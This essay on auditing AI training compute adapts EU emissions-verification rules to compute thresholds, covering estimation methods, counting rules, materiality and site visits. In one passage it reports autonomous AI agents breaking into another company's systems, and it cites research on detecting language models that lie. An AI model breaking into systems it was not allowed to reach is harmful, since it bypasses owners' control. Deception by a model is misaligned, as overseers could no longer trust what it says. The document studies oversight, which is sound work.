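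To get one number, the study would take the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). When the estimates differ by a typical factor of 1.4, this mean is about 18% away from each. One of the study's annexes instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower when the estimates differ. The choice could decide whether a model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the parameter method gives 0.75 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.98 × 10^25, below it.

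Averaging also hides the reason for the gap. The AVR has a better procedure for cases where one plant pipes carbon dioxide to another and both plants measure the flow. The verifier first checks whether the uncertainty of the two measuring systems can explain the difference, and whether the report uses the correct average. If uncertainty can't explain it, the verifier checks whether the operators have adjusted the figures conservatively and with the authority's approval. A compute auditor could likewise look for the cause of a gap before accepting any average.

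The tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance is much too wide for an auditor. It may suit a regulator that sees only documents and wants to avoid false accusations. The AVR requires a verifier to ask for an explanation, with evidence, whenever figures differ significantly from what it expected. For a completed training run, a compute auditor could reasonably ask for an explanation when the two estimates differ by more than about a quarter.

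### Two totals for Llama 3.1 405B

The parameter formula gave about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, the same total that Meta reports for pre-training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024).

For the hardware method, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. Notes on Meta's paper at aarnphm.pages.dev put utilisation at 38% to 43%. Nvidia gives the chip's 16-bit peak as 989 × 10^12 operations per second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the two ends of the range are:

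(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.43 ≈ 4.7 × 10^25

The hardware total is therefore 10% to 25% higher than the parameter total, which doesn't necessarily mean that Meta made a mistake. The fuller calculation, which allows for very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 and closes part of the gap. The chip-hours may also include work that the parameter formula leaves out, such as post-training or training that Meta had to repeat after a crash. An auditor with the logs could narrow the range by matching each period's utilisation to its chip-hours.

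The notes at aarnphm.pages.dev also contain an example of the doubled peak speed, since they give the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,978 × 10^12 operations per second. With that peak, the hardware total would be 8.3 to 9.4 × 10^25. An auditor could catch the error by dividing two other figures in the same notes, 380 × 10^12 operations per second and the 38% utilisation paired with it, which imply a peak of about 1,000 × 10^12. The tenfold test would miss the error, because the inflated total is only about 2.2 to 2.5 times the parameter total.

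The notes also give 54 days for pre-training. On 16,384 chips, that would be about 21 million chip-hours and, at 43% utilisation, no more than 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is less than the parameter total, so the 54 days probably cover only part of the run.

None of these discrepancies changes which laws apply, because every total, including the wrong ones, falls between the European threshold of 10^25 and California's 10^26.

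### A claim of 9.2 × 10^24

A much smaller error could matter for a developer that reports 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and says its model is below the European threshold. The error that would take it to the threshold, as a share of the reported figure, is:

(10^25 − 9.2 × 10^24) ÷ (9.2 × 10^24) ≈ 8.7%

That difference is smaller than the smallest gap between the two methods for Llama. Reporting 38% utilisation when the true figure was 41.3% would produce it, and so would reporting a run of a little over 65 days as 60 days.

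The Commission's 30% margin is too wide to settle such a case. A developer that reports 9.2 × 10^24 could have a true total of up to about 1.2 × 10^25, and any report from roughly 7.7 × 10^24 up to the threshold has the same problem. A developer that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could also be just below the threshold. The annex doesn't explain what a provider in this range should do.

An error of 8.7% would exceed the AVR's percentage levels, but a smaller error could still hide a crossing of the 10^25 threshold. If a developer reports 9.8 × 10^24 and the true total is 1.001 × 10^25, the error is only about 2.1%, and a scheme with only a 5% level would let it pass. Under the AVR's other test, the error would be material because it changes how the authority must treat the model. That test mostly supplements the percentages for emissions, but it would be the main test for compute thresholds.

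### What belongs in the total

All of this assumes everyone agrees on which operations to count. Disagreement about that can change the total much more than an arithmetic mistake can.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a developer uses on a project. They worry that a narrow rule would encourage developers to shift work into whichever activities it exempts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training a "teacher" model, whose output DeepSeek used to train and improve DeepSeek-V3, a technique called distillation.

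The Commission's guidelines take a middle course. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines list several exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower count. The main differences are:

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and abandoned runs | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
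| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Leave out if reusable | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Combining existing models into a mixture of experts | Count the largest | Count all | Count all, except free models from others |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Count | May leave out |

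In Europe, the guidelines therefore settle some cases that an auditor would otherwise have to decide. The ten merged models would count as 10^26 FLOP, and recomputation to save memory would not count.

To see how much the choice matters, imagine a developer with perfect records:

- Pre-training took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning 1 × 10^24.
- Another of its models, which had taken 2 × 10^25 to train, spent 2.5 × 10^24 writing private training data.
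- The developer abandoned an earlier run after 3 × 10^24.

The total is 8 × 10^24 under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose, below the European threshold. It is 1.05 × 10^25 under the Commission's guidelines, just above the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count 3.35 × 10^25, more than four times the lowest figure. The totals differ because the counting rules differ, not because anyone made an error.

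The highest total isn't necessarily the best one for applying the law. Casper and colleagues didn't write their principles for a particular statute and don't recommend a threshold. If regulators adopted the broad count and kept the limit at 10^25, the rule would cover more models, and they might then want to raise the limit.

Their worry about loopholes still seems justified. The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The developer in the example could publish its dataset before training and argue that its total had fallen from 1.05 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar move. They would generally exempt free resources, but suggest that regulators still count any that the same developer released within, for example, the six months before the project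 began.

Generating training data can also take more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. All three proposals would count the self-play, but a rule that excluded it would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Post-training's share of compute varies between models. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, added about 1% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with the 20% that post-training took for DeepSeek's R1. An auditor therefore can't assume that leaving out post-training is a minor error.

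To save paperwork, the study would let providers leave small activities out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The study notes that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten, and that reasoning holds for a model far from the threshold. But a developer could track 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in detail and leave out 2 × 10^24 spread over small jobs, which is 19% of the total. The true total would then be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above a threshold of 10^25.

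Counting compute broadly closes loopholes but makes the total harder to measure. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's closed model may not know how many operations were used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the data's price and the usual cost of compute, much as financial accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by more than 30%.

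They would also require an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. This would help an auditor a great deal, because an auditor who sees only a total can't tell whether two people disagree about the arithmetic or about the rule. The auditor could check each item separately and shouldn't use the margin of error to excuse a missing one. If the rules count compute used to generate synthetic data, a developer that leaves out 2 × 10^24 FLOP of it has made an omission, not an imprecise measurement.

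The report would also have to name the definition of compute it uses, because one model can have two correct totals. For purposes other than the systemic-risk threshold, such as deciding whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

### A fixed percentage or a tighter limit near the threshold

A fixed percentage tolerance works well for emissions because operators must surrender one allowance for every tonne. A plant that understates its emissions by 3% surrenders about 3% too few allowances, whatever its size. An error in a compute claim may have no legal effect unless it hides that a model has crossed a compute threshold, in which case a whole set of duties goes unmet. Under the guidelines, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from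 2 August 2026.

Copying the AVR's size categories would make this worse, because the AVR is strictest for the largest plants. The equivalent rule for AI would demand the most precision for models far above the threshold, where it matters least. It makes little difference to the AI Office whether Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 or 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A better rule would tie the tolerance to how far the claimed figure is from the threshold. For a claim below 10^25 FLOP, the limit could be 30% or the error that would bring the true total up to the threshold, whichever is smaller.

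| Reported training compute (FLOP) | Error that would reach 10^25 | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 233% | 30% |
| 7 × 10^24 | 43% | 30% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% |
| 9.2 × 10^24 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

This would spare a developer whose training run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP from measuring compute more precisely than necessary, and an error that hid the fact that a run had crossed a threshold would always count as material.

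Measurement may not be accurate enough near the threshold. At 9.8 × 10^24, an auditor would have to be sure of the total to within 2%, and the two methods can easily disagree by more than that even when the developer is honest. One possible answer, based on the AVR's treatment of missing data, is to make whoever keeps the records bear the consequences of the uncertainty. If the auditor could not rule out a crossing, the developer would have to notify the Commission as if the model had crossed. To avoid this, a developer could keep better logs or plan a smaller run.

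Such a rule would in effect lower the threshold for developers with poor records. It might need new legislation, because Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies its presumption only above 10^25. Under current law, the auditor could instead report that the figure was too close to the threshold to confirm the claim, and the Commission could look at the model's capabilities.

Another weakness is that the tolerance would depend on the figure the developer reports. A developer that had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 7 × 10^24 and qualify for the loosest limit. The error would still be material if the auditor found it. But verifiers under the AVR consider the materiality level when they decide how much data to sample, so a compute auditor who did the same might check this understated report less closely. The auditor should therefore decide how much to check partly from how much computation the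 developer's chips could have done in the time available.

The tolerance should also depend on when the developer makes the claim. A 30% margin is sensible for a forecast, because nobody knows the exact utilisation of a run that hasn't started. Once the run is over, the margin could be much smaller because the logs exist. Using published figures alone, the hardware total for Llama 3.1 405B is about 3% to 16% above the fuller parameter calculation. With full access to the logs, 10% looks achievable for a finished run, although regulators would need to test that on real records before writing it into a rule. The AVR's 5% would probably be too strict at first.

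## What level of assurance an auditor could give

Once a scheme has set a tolerance, such as 10% for a finished training run, it must decide how sure the auditor has to be that no larger error remains. Auditors call this the level of assurance, and they mostly use two levels, reasonable and limited.

### What the auditor does at each level

The European Commission's AVR requires reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, for every emissions report. At the German ammonia plant, the verifier therefore has to test whether the operator's controls work, follow the data from the meters to the final report, compare figures with outside sources and recalculate some of them. If the report passes these checks, the verifier states positively that it is free from material misstatement.

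Limited assurance takes less work and ends in a weaker statement, usually a negative one: the auditor found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Under guidelines on company sustainability reports from CEAOB (2024), the committee of European audit regulators, the auditor must understand the company, identify where errors are likely and look into those places, but may do so mainly by questioning staff and analysing trends. Tracing individual figures to their source and testing the company's controls are optional. In the first year, the auditor may skip the usual risk assessment and instead pick out the disclosures most likely to be wrong.

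An auditor giving limited assurance on a compute claim might ask the engineers how they calculated utilisation, compare the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate, and stop if the answers made sense. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also sample the scheduler's logs, recalculate utilisation from them and find out who can edit them.

ISO 14064-3, the international standard for verifying greenhouse gas statements, recognises both reasonable and limited assurance, as do the accountancy profession's international assurance standards. The AVR requires verifiers to aim for reasonable assurance. A verifier that follows the recognised standards is presumed to meet many of the AVR's requirements, but Article 4 excludes this one from the presumption.

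### Four possible opinions

Under Article 27 of the AVR, a verification ends in one of four opinions. The compute examples are new.

| Opinion on the report | How a compute audit might reach it |
|---|---|
| It is satisfactory | The auditor traces the total to the logs and finds no material error |
| It contains material misstatements that the company has not corrected | The developer left out its reinforcement learning and refuses to add it |
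| The scope was too limited to conclude | Three weeks of logs are missing |
| Breaches of the monitoring plan or permit leave too little clarity to conclude | The developer changed how it measured utilisation halfway through, against its own plan, and can't reconstruct the effect |

A report can be satisfactory even if the operator left some misstatements uncorrected, but the verifier has to describe each one, with its size and the reason it isn't material. In a compute audit, that detail would help the AI Office when a total is close to the threshold.

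The third opinion would probably be the most useful for compute, because it lets an auditor decline to confirm a figure without accusing the client of anything. Article 28 allows it when data are missing, the operator has provided too little information, or the monitoring plan is unclear or lacks the authority's approval. Nobody approves monitoring plans for compute, so an auditor who applied Article 28 literally could give this opinion in every compute audit today.

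### How much testing is enough

The AVR uses the term verification risk for the chance that a verifier gives the wrong opinion on a report that contains a material misstatement. This risk depends on inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. The AVR gives no formula, but auditing textbooks usually multiply the three:

verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a developer's compute figure contains a material error before anyone has checked it, and a 0.4 chance that the developer's own checks would miss such an error. The auditor wants a verification risk of no more than 5%. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

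0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25

The auditor's tests may therefore miss a material error one time in four, because the other two factors already make an undetected error fairly unlikely. Now suppose the auditor can't rely on the developer's controls, perhaps because the engineer who calculates the figure can also edit the logs. Control risk rises to 1, and detection risk has to fall:

0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 1) = 0.10

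Suppose the run left thousands of usage records, and a material error would affect at least 5% of them. If the auditor checks n records at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is at most 0.95^n. Checking 28 records brings that chance below 0.25, and checking 45 brings it below 0.10, so weak controls increase the testing by about 60%. If the auditor also treated an error as certain, with an inherent risk of 1, the sample would have to grow to 59.

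If a verifier finds a fault in the sample, the AVR requires them to ask what caused it and then decide whether to test more.

In the same model, an auditor who accepted a verification risk of 15% would need to check only six records when the controls were good. At 20%, the auditor would need no tests, since 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2. Limited assurance has no agreed percentage, so two auditors could use the same negative wording after very different amounts of work.

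The formula is less exact than it looks, because the auditor has to guess the first two numbers, and multiplying them works only if they are unrelated. They would be related if a developer that wanted to hide that it had crossed the threshold both falsified the figure and disabled the check that would have caught it, as it might. A larger sample also can't reveal a record the auditor never received.

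### The declared figure and everything else

An auditor with good logs could plausibly give reasonable assurance about the declared compute total for one finished run. Assurance that the developer has no other run above the threshold is much harder to give, because the auditor would need a complete list of what the developer's chips did, and the developer's own report can't serve as that list.

The AVR requires verifiers of airline emissions to check that an airline has reported all its flights against air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, which helps to manage air traffic across Europe. A flight that the airline leaves out of its report will still appear in those data. Nobody keeps a comparable record of training runs, although cloud providers' bills and registers of large clusters could supply parts of one.

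Even when the auditor can see all of a developer's own chips, ruling out an undeclared run requires a very complete account of their use. A developer that owns 20,000 H100s and keeps them available all year has about 175 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 4% of that total, so the auditor would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours to rule one out. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99%. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier to rule out, because the auditor of the smaller developer could leave more than a third of the chip-hours unexplained.

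Buying more chips doesn't make a declared run harder to check in this way. The auditor also has to establish that the explanations are true, since a job labelled as customer service might be training. None of this covers chips the auditor doesn't know about.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues think two levels are too few for AI companies and propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The table lists what matters most for compute. The costs are the paper's rough estimates for whole safety audits.

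| Level | Evidence about compute | Undeclared training runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements about its training, over a few weeks to a few months | Not detectable | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs and records of how the company allocates compute, over months | Not detectable | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and continuous monitoring over several years | Major runs detectable, if the compute accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year |
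| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logging, checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small runs detectable | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, when the paper appeared, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, though neither level would reveal an undeclared training run.

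AAL-1 corresponds fairly well to traditional limited assurance. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports "no evidence" of a dangerous ability, which is the negative form usual for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit.

Reasonable assurance has no exact counterpart among the AALs, but for a single compute figure it seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, whereas the AVR requires a verifier to show professional scepticism by recognising that the report may be materially wrong. An AAL-3 conclusion should be "highly likely to be true", which sounds like reasonable assurance, but reaching one takes a multiyear engagement.

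The AAL scale is hard to compare with the traditional levels of assurance because each step up widens the audit as well as deepening it, until it covers the whole company. The traditional levels only change how thoroughly the auditor examines a given claim. An auditor could read every log from one run and be rightly confident of its total, yet know nothing about the developer's other clusters. That result doesn't fit well anywhere on the AAL scale. A compute scheme would do better to assign a level of assurance to each claim than to the developer as a whole.

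### Why the EU settled for limited assurance on sustainability

An obvious plan for a young profession is to start with limited assurance and move to a higher level later. The EU tried this with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which required large companies to publish information on their environmental and social impacts and obtain limited assurance on it. The long-term aim was assurance similar to that for financial accounts. The Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if an assessment found that level feasible for auditors and companies.

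The directive gives several reasons for the slow start. No agreed standard existed, so people might have understood reasonable assurance differently, especially for forecasts and descriptions in words. The market for this kind of assurance needed time to develop. Reasonable assurance also costs more, and a gradual approach would spread the increase over time.

In February 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cancelled the planned second stage by removing the requirement to adopt reasonable assurance standards, to spare companies the extra cost. It also postponed the deadline for the limited assurance standards from October 2026 to July 2027. According to Accountancy Europe (2024), which represents the profession, those standards are to build on the international standard ISSA 5000, with additions and possibly some omissions. The European Commission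 is collecting views on them through its *Targeted consultation on limited assurance standard*, which opened in November 2026 and runs until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

The argument from cost is weaker for compute. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 7 million chip-hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 7%, and checking one compute total should cost much less than a safety audit like that. Auditing a finished run also doesn't involve checking forecasts or written descriptions. The shortage of auditors and standards is a better reason to start with a low level of assurance, since compute auditing has no established market.

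Even reasonable assurance would guarantee little about a training run that has not started. Under the 2022 directive, a reasonable assurance opinion on forward-looking information confirms only that the company prepared it according to the applicable standards. A compute auditor could similarly confirm that a developer followed the Commission's guidelines when it forecast 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but not that the run would stay below 10^25 FLOP.

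### Where limited assurance would be enough

The main danger of starting with limited assurance is that readers will mistake it for a higher level of assurance. A customer who reads that an independent auditor has looked at a developer's compute figure will probably not consider whether the conclusion is positive or negative. A small review can easily sound more thorough than it was. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

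The same paper offers some evidence on what lighter checks can achieve. In its experiments, an auditor estimating how unequally a model treated two groups gained more from extra data and computing power than from deeper access to the model. Deeper access was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The experiments used small models and did not involve training records, so the parallel with compute audits is loose. But the results fit the audit risk model, in which a light check is adequate only if the auditor has good reason to trust the developer's controls.

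A developer that reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have crossed the European threshold only if its figure were too low by more than a factor of three. Limited assurance should be enough for that claim, provided the developer's chips could not easily have done much more computation in the time available. At 9.2 × 10^24, an error of 8.7% would matter, so only reasonable assurance would be useful. If too few auditors can provide reasonable assurance at first, those who can should start with the claims closest to the threshold.

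The auditor should also give separate conclusions on the declared figure and on other runs. The first could be positive. The second would usually be negative and should name the clusters and months the auditor examined, and any chips the developer is known to rent elsewhere. An auditor who saw only the records of the declared run should give no conclusion about other runs. The scheme could reserve the word "audit" for reasonable assurance. Accountants already do something similar with financial statements, calling a limited assurance engagement a review.

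## Whether auditors must visit, and what they should visit

The EU normally requires emissions verifiers to visit the plant, even though they could do much of their work remotely because meter readings and fuel invoices are easy to send. An auditor of AI training compute could similarly read a cluster's logs from another country.

### What a verifier does at the plant

Under Article 21 of the European Commission's AVR, the verifier visits the site at least once during the verification, and the operator must let the verifier in. At the ammonia plant in Germany, the verifier would look at the gas meters and monitoring systems in operation and interview the people who run them. If staff at company headquarters process the data, the verifier uses its risk analysis to decide whether to go there too.

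The visit also helps the verifier find what the report left out. The verifier has to check the installation's boundaries and whether the report covers every fuel and emission source. A boiler missing from the monitoring plan may also be missing from all the records the operator supplies, but someone walking round the site can see it.

European Commission guidance from June 2025 lists the risks of not visiting a site. The verifier may be unable to confirm that meters are properly installed and maintained, that nobody has changed the monitoring without approval, or that the company's controls work in practice. The guidance is for ETS2, a second EU trading system that covers companies supplying fuel for buildings and road transport, but the same risks exist at a plant.

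### When a verifier may stay away

Article 31 allows a verifier to skip the visit if its risk analysis supports this and it can reach all the relevant data remotely. The plant must also fit one of the situations in Article 32, and the competent authority has to approve (except for plants with low emissions). The main situations are:

- The plant emits no more than 500,000 tonnes a year, burns only natural gas, and measures it with a legally controlled billing meter. Similar rules cover some simple plants that burn one other fuel.
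- Nobody works at the site, its meters send their readings directly to another location, and one person there is responsible for all the data.
- The site is hard to reach, such as an offshore platform, and sends its data to a central office.

For unmanned and remote sites, the operator or a laboratory must already have inspected the meters on site. The operator then has to show, with a signed document or dated photographs, that nothing has changed since.

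The verifier must always visit when it verifies a plant's emissions for the first time, when it has not visited in the two preceding reporting periods, or when the monitoring plan has changed significantly. A verifier that visited for the 2025 report could skip 2026 and 2027 but would have to return for 2028. The verifier must visit the ammonia plant every year, because the plant is too large for the gas exemption and is neither unmanned nor remote.

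The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*, which tracks efforts to simplify EU law, presents these waivers as a way to reduce the cost of verification. But under the Commission's ETS2 guidance, a verifier can't rely on the authority's approval to skip a visit if its own risk analysis indicates that one is needed. Skipping early visits can create work later, because a verifier that doesn't visit until the third year may then find an error that has recurred since the first.

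### The 2020 lockdowns and virtual visits

Verifiers were finishing their checks of 2019 emissions when the first COVID-19 lockdowns began in March 2020. *NAB experiences with Virtual Site Visits* (Hissnauer, 2020), a presentation for EA, reports that they completed almost all of these checks without virtual visits. *CA experience of Virtual Site Visits* (Prendergast, 2020), prepared for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, reports that verifiers there made their site visits as normal. The lockdowns disrupted verification under the EU's separate scheme for ships more, because much of that work fell in March and April.

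Visits were a problem for the next cycle, and national authorities began to improvise. OPRED (2020), the British regulator for offshore oil and gas, offered to consider waiving visits if the verifier judged the risk of missing an error acceptable and proposed other ways to check. Ireland issued draft guidance in October that allowed virtual visits when health restrictions ruled out physical ones. If a virtual visit did not meet the guidance's conditions, the Irish agency could reject the emissions report and require the operator to have it verified again, with a physical visit, once restrictions ended.

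Questions about COVID-19 led to a change in the AVR, according to the European Union's *Main take-aways from the September AV Training Event* (2020). The EU adopted the amendment, Regulation 2020/2084, on 14 December 2020, and it applied from the start of 2021. It added Article 34a, which permits a virtual visit only when serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances outside the operator's control prevent a physical visit and can't be overcome with reasonable efforts.

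The operator must apply to the competent authority with evidence of the obstacle, a description of how the virtual visit will work, the verifier's risk analysis, and the steps the verifier will take to keep the risk of a wrong opinion low. In a national health emergency that affects many plants, the authority can authorise virtual visits for all of them at once and review the evidence afterwards. In every case, Article 34a still requires someone to visit in person "without undue delay".

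A further amendment in May 2024 lets an airline's verifier choose a virtual visit without an emergency or official approval (Article 34b), provided its risk analysis supports this and it can access all the data remotely. The verifier must still visit in person the first time, after two periods without a physical visit, after a significant change to the monitoring plan, or if the EU's emissions registry did not show the airline as compliant for the previous year. The 2024 rules also require verifiers to report the dates of virtual visits, the reasons for them and, where Article 34a or 34b applies, the date of the last physical visit.

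EA gives accreditation bodies more freedom to replace visits with remote checks than the AVR gives most verifiers. Its *Guidance on Remote Assessments* (2022) treats remote assessment as one of the ordinary techniques an accreditation body may choose, as long as it achieves the same objective as the on-site assessment it replaces.

### What remote checking misses and saves

Hissnauer expects virtual visits to work as well as physical ones at simple plants, if the verifier is experienced. At complex plants, where materials and heat flow between several units, boundaries are difficult to inspect through a camera. Control rooms hold more data than a verifier can easily check over a video link, some evidence exists only on paper at the plant, and safety or data protection rules may restrict cameras. Hissnauer would rule out virtual visits when the verifier is new to the operator.

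The savings come from less safety preparation and less travel between sites. Hissnauer also counts it as a benefit that the operator has to demonstrate its system instead of letting the verifier look around, and that everyone is expected to pay closer attention.

This is weak evidence. Hissnauer acknowledges that experience in the EU ETS was limited and reports no count of missed errors or hours saved. Prendergast describes a single virtual visit, which a verifier made for the final report of a site that was closing. The verifier gave reasonable assurance, but nobody repeated the check in person to see whether it had missed anything. Prendergast still concludes that a virtual visit does not replace a real one.

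### The site of a compute claim

The AVR defines an airline's "site" as the places where the airline manages its monitoring and keeps the data, so the verifier goes to an office and doesn't have to inspect the aircraft. The definition for fuel suppliers under ETS2 is similar, so their verifiers can skip most storage tanks. They still have to inspect the meters if the supplier uses its own. If a trading partner owns the meter, the verifier may be able to rely on evidence that it is accurate enough.

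A compute claim has three possible sites, and each would give an auditor different evidence:

| Place | What the auditor could establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | How many chips it holds, of what type, and whether the inventory lists them all | What the chips did last month |
| Developer's office | How staff calculate the total, which jobs they count and who can edit the logs | Chips that never reported to the logging software |
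| Cloud provider's records | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | What the chips computed, and any chips from elsewhere |

By analogy with airlines, the site to visit would be the developer's office. Most of an auditor's questions are best asked there, because that is where the engineer who calculates utilisation and whoever decides that a job was an abandoned experiment work. But a developer that owns its chips has no outside record comparable to an airline's air traffic data, so an auditor who visited only the office would have to rely on the developer's own list of its chips.

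Suppose a developer's inventory lists 16,384 H100s in 2,048 servers, but the hall contains 2,560 servers. All of them worked on a run that the developer reports as 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the true total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the European threshold. Checking that the listed servers are in the hall would not reveal the extra 512. An auditor can find them by picking servers at random in the hall and looking for them in the inventory. Each pick has a 20% chance of being an unlisted server, and 14 picks have about a 96% chance of including at least one. This test needs someone in the hall, or at least a live video link on which the auditor, not the developer, chooses where the camera points.

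A compute scheme could therefore treat a developer's own chips like a plant and its rented chips like an airline's fuel. For owned chips, the auditor would visit both the office and the data centre. For rented chips, the auditor could visit the office and get the billing records directly from the cloud company. If the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, the chips should count as owned.

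The timing of the visit matters more than it does for emissions. An ammonia plant will be running much the same way months later, but a training run ends after a few months and the chips move on to other work. An auditor who visits during the run can compare the jobs listed in the scheduler with the power the building is drawing. If the scheduler lists 16,384 H100s, they should draw roughly 23 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and the cooling. If the power meter shows 31 megawatts, the auditor can ask what is using the other eight while the people who know are still on site.

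Most of the AVR's rules on compulsory visits would transfer easily. An auditor should always visit for a developer's first audit and after a significant change in how the developer measures compute. But the three-year interval is too long, because a developer could build and fill a new data centre in that time. It would be safer to require a visit to every owned cluster during its first large run. The best candidate for a waiver would be a small developer that rents all its chips from one unrelated cloud company and whose bill is far too small to cover a run of 10^25 FLOP. The main figure would come from a supplier with its own reasons to measure correctly, as it does at a gas-fired plant with a billing meter.

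### Reading the logs without taking them away

A compute auditor needs the scheduler's logs. The easiest way to provide them is for the developer to export a file and send it, but the auditor then can't tell whether the export was complete. The AVR requires verifiers to follow data from the primary source to the final report, and an exported file is one step removed from that source.

It would be better for the auditor to run the search. The auditor could do this at the developer's office, on a machine the developer monitors, or through a remote account that can read the logs but not change them. A remote account with access to a large cluster's live system would attract attackers, so the developer might prefer to give access to a separate copy of the database. The auditor would then need to visit at least once to confirm that the copy matches the original.

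Confidentiality rules affect what the auditor should keep. The AVR requires verifiers to keep what they learn confidential, but also to show their internal files to the competent authority on request. Those files must be complete enough for the accreditation body to judge the work. If a developer hands its logs to an auditor, both public bodies might also be able to read them.

If the logs stay in the developer's building, the independent reviewer would have only the auditor's notes. To check the logs themselves, the reviewer could use the same room or remote account as the auditor. The auditor's file could hold the searches, their results and a cryptographic commitment to each log, which would reveal any later edits. The developer would have to keep the original logs for some years so that the accreditation body could repeat a search.

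The auditor doesn't need access to the model itself. Goyal and colleagues point out that even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to extract training data from it or use its answers to train a competing model. A compute audit avoids those risks because counting operations doesn't require sending the model any questions.

### Clusters in other countries

A European regulator can't easily inspect a data centre in Texas, but a developer can agree to let its auditor in. If another company owns the building, the developer has to secure that right in its contract with the owner before training starts. The auditor's firm might not have to send its own employees, because the AVR lets a verifier contract individuals to do part of the work, provided it takes full responsibility for them. Under the same rule, a firm in Berlin could hire a qualified person in Texas to check servers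 against the inventory.

Some countries may refuse entry to foreign auditors, or a developer may claim that they do. Article 34a suggests a reasonable test, since it accepts only obstacles that are unforeseeable and outside the operator's control. A war that closed the border after training began would qualify, but a ban on foreign inspectors already in force when the developer chose the location would not.

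If the auditor can't enter the site and has no good substitute for a visit, its opinion should be that the scope was too limited to reach a conclusion. The developer would then have no confirmed figure, which should make it think harder about where it trains its models.

### An experiment on auditors' access

Developers and auditors often argue about access without knowing how much difference it makes. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They used a small neural network as the auditor and varied how far it could see into a model's internal calculations, how many questions it could ask, and how much computing capacity it had for analysing the answers. The auditor had to detect unfairness, manipulated answers, and lies by language models.

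In lie-detection tests on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, seeing one layer of internal calculations was crucial. Deeper access was not crucial, and it did not always help when the lies were of a kind the auditor had not met in training, though more computing capacity did help with those. The paper also found that one resource could sometimes replace another, so an auditor refused one kind of access might be able to bargain for another resource.

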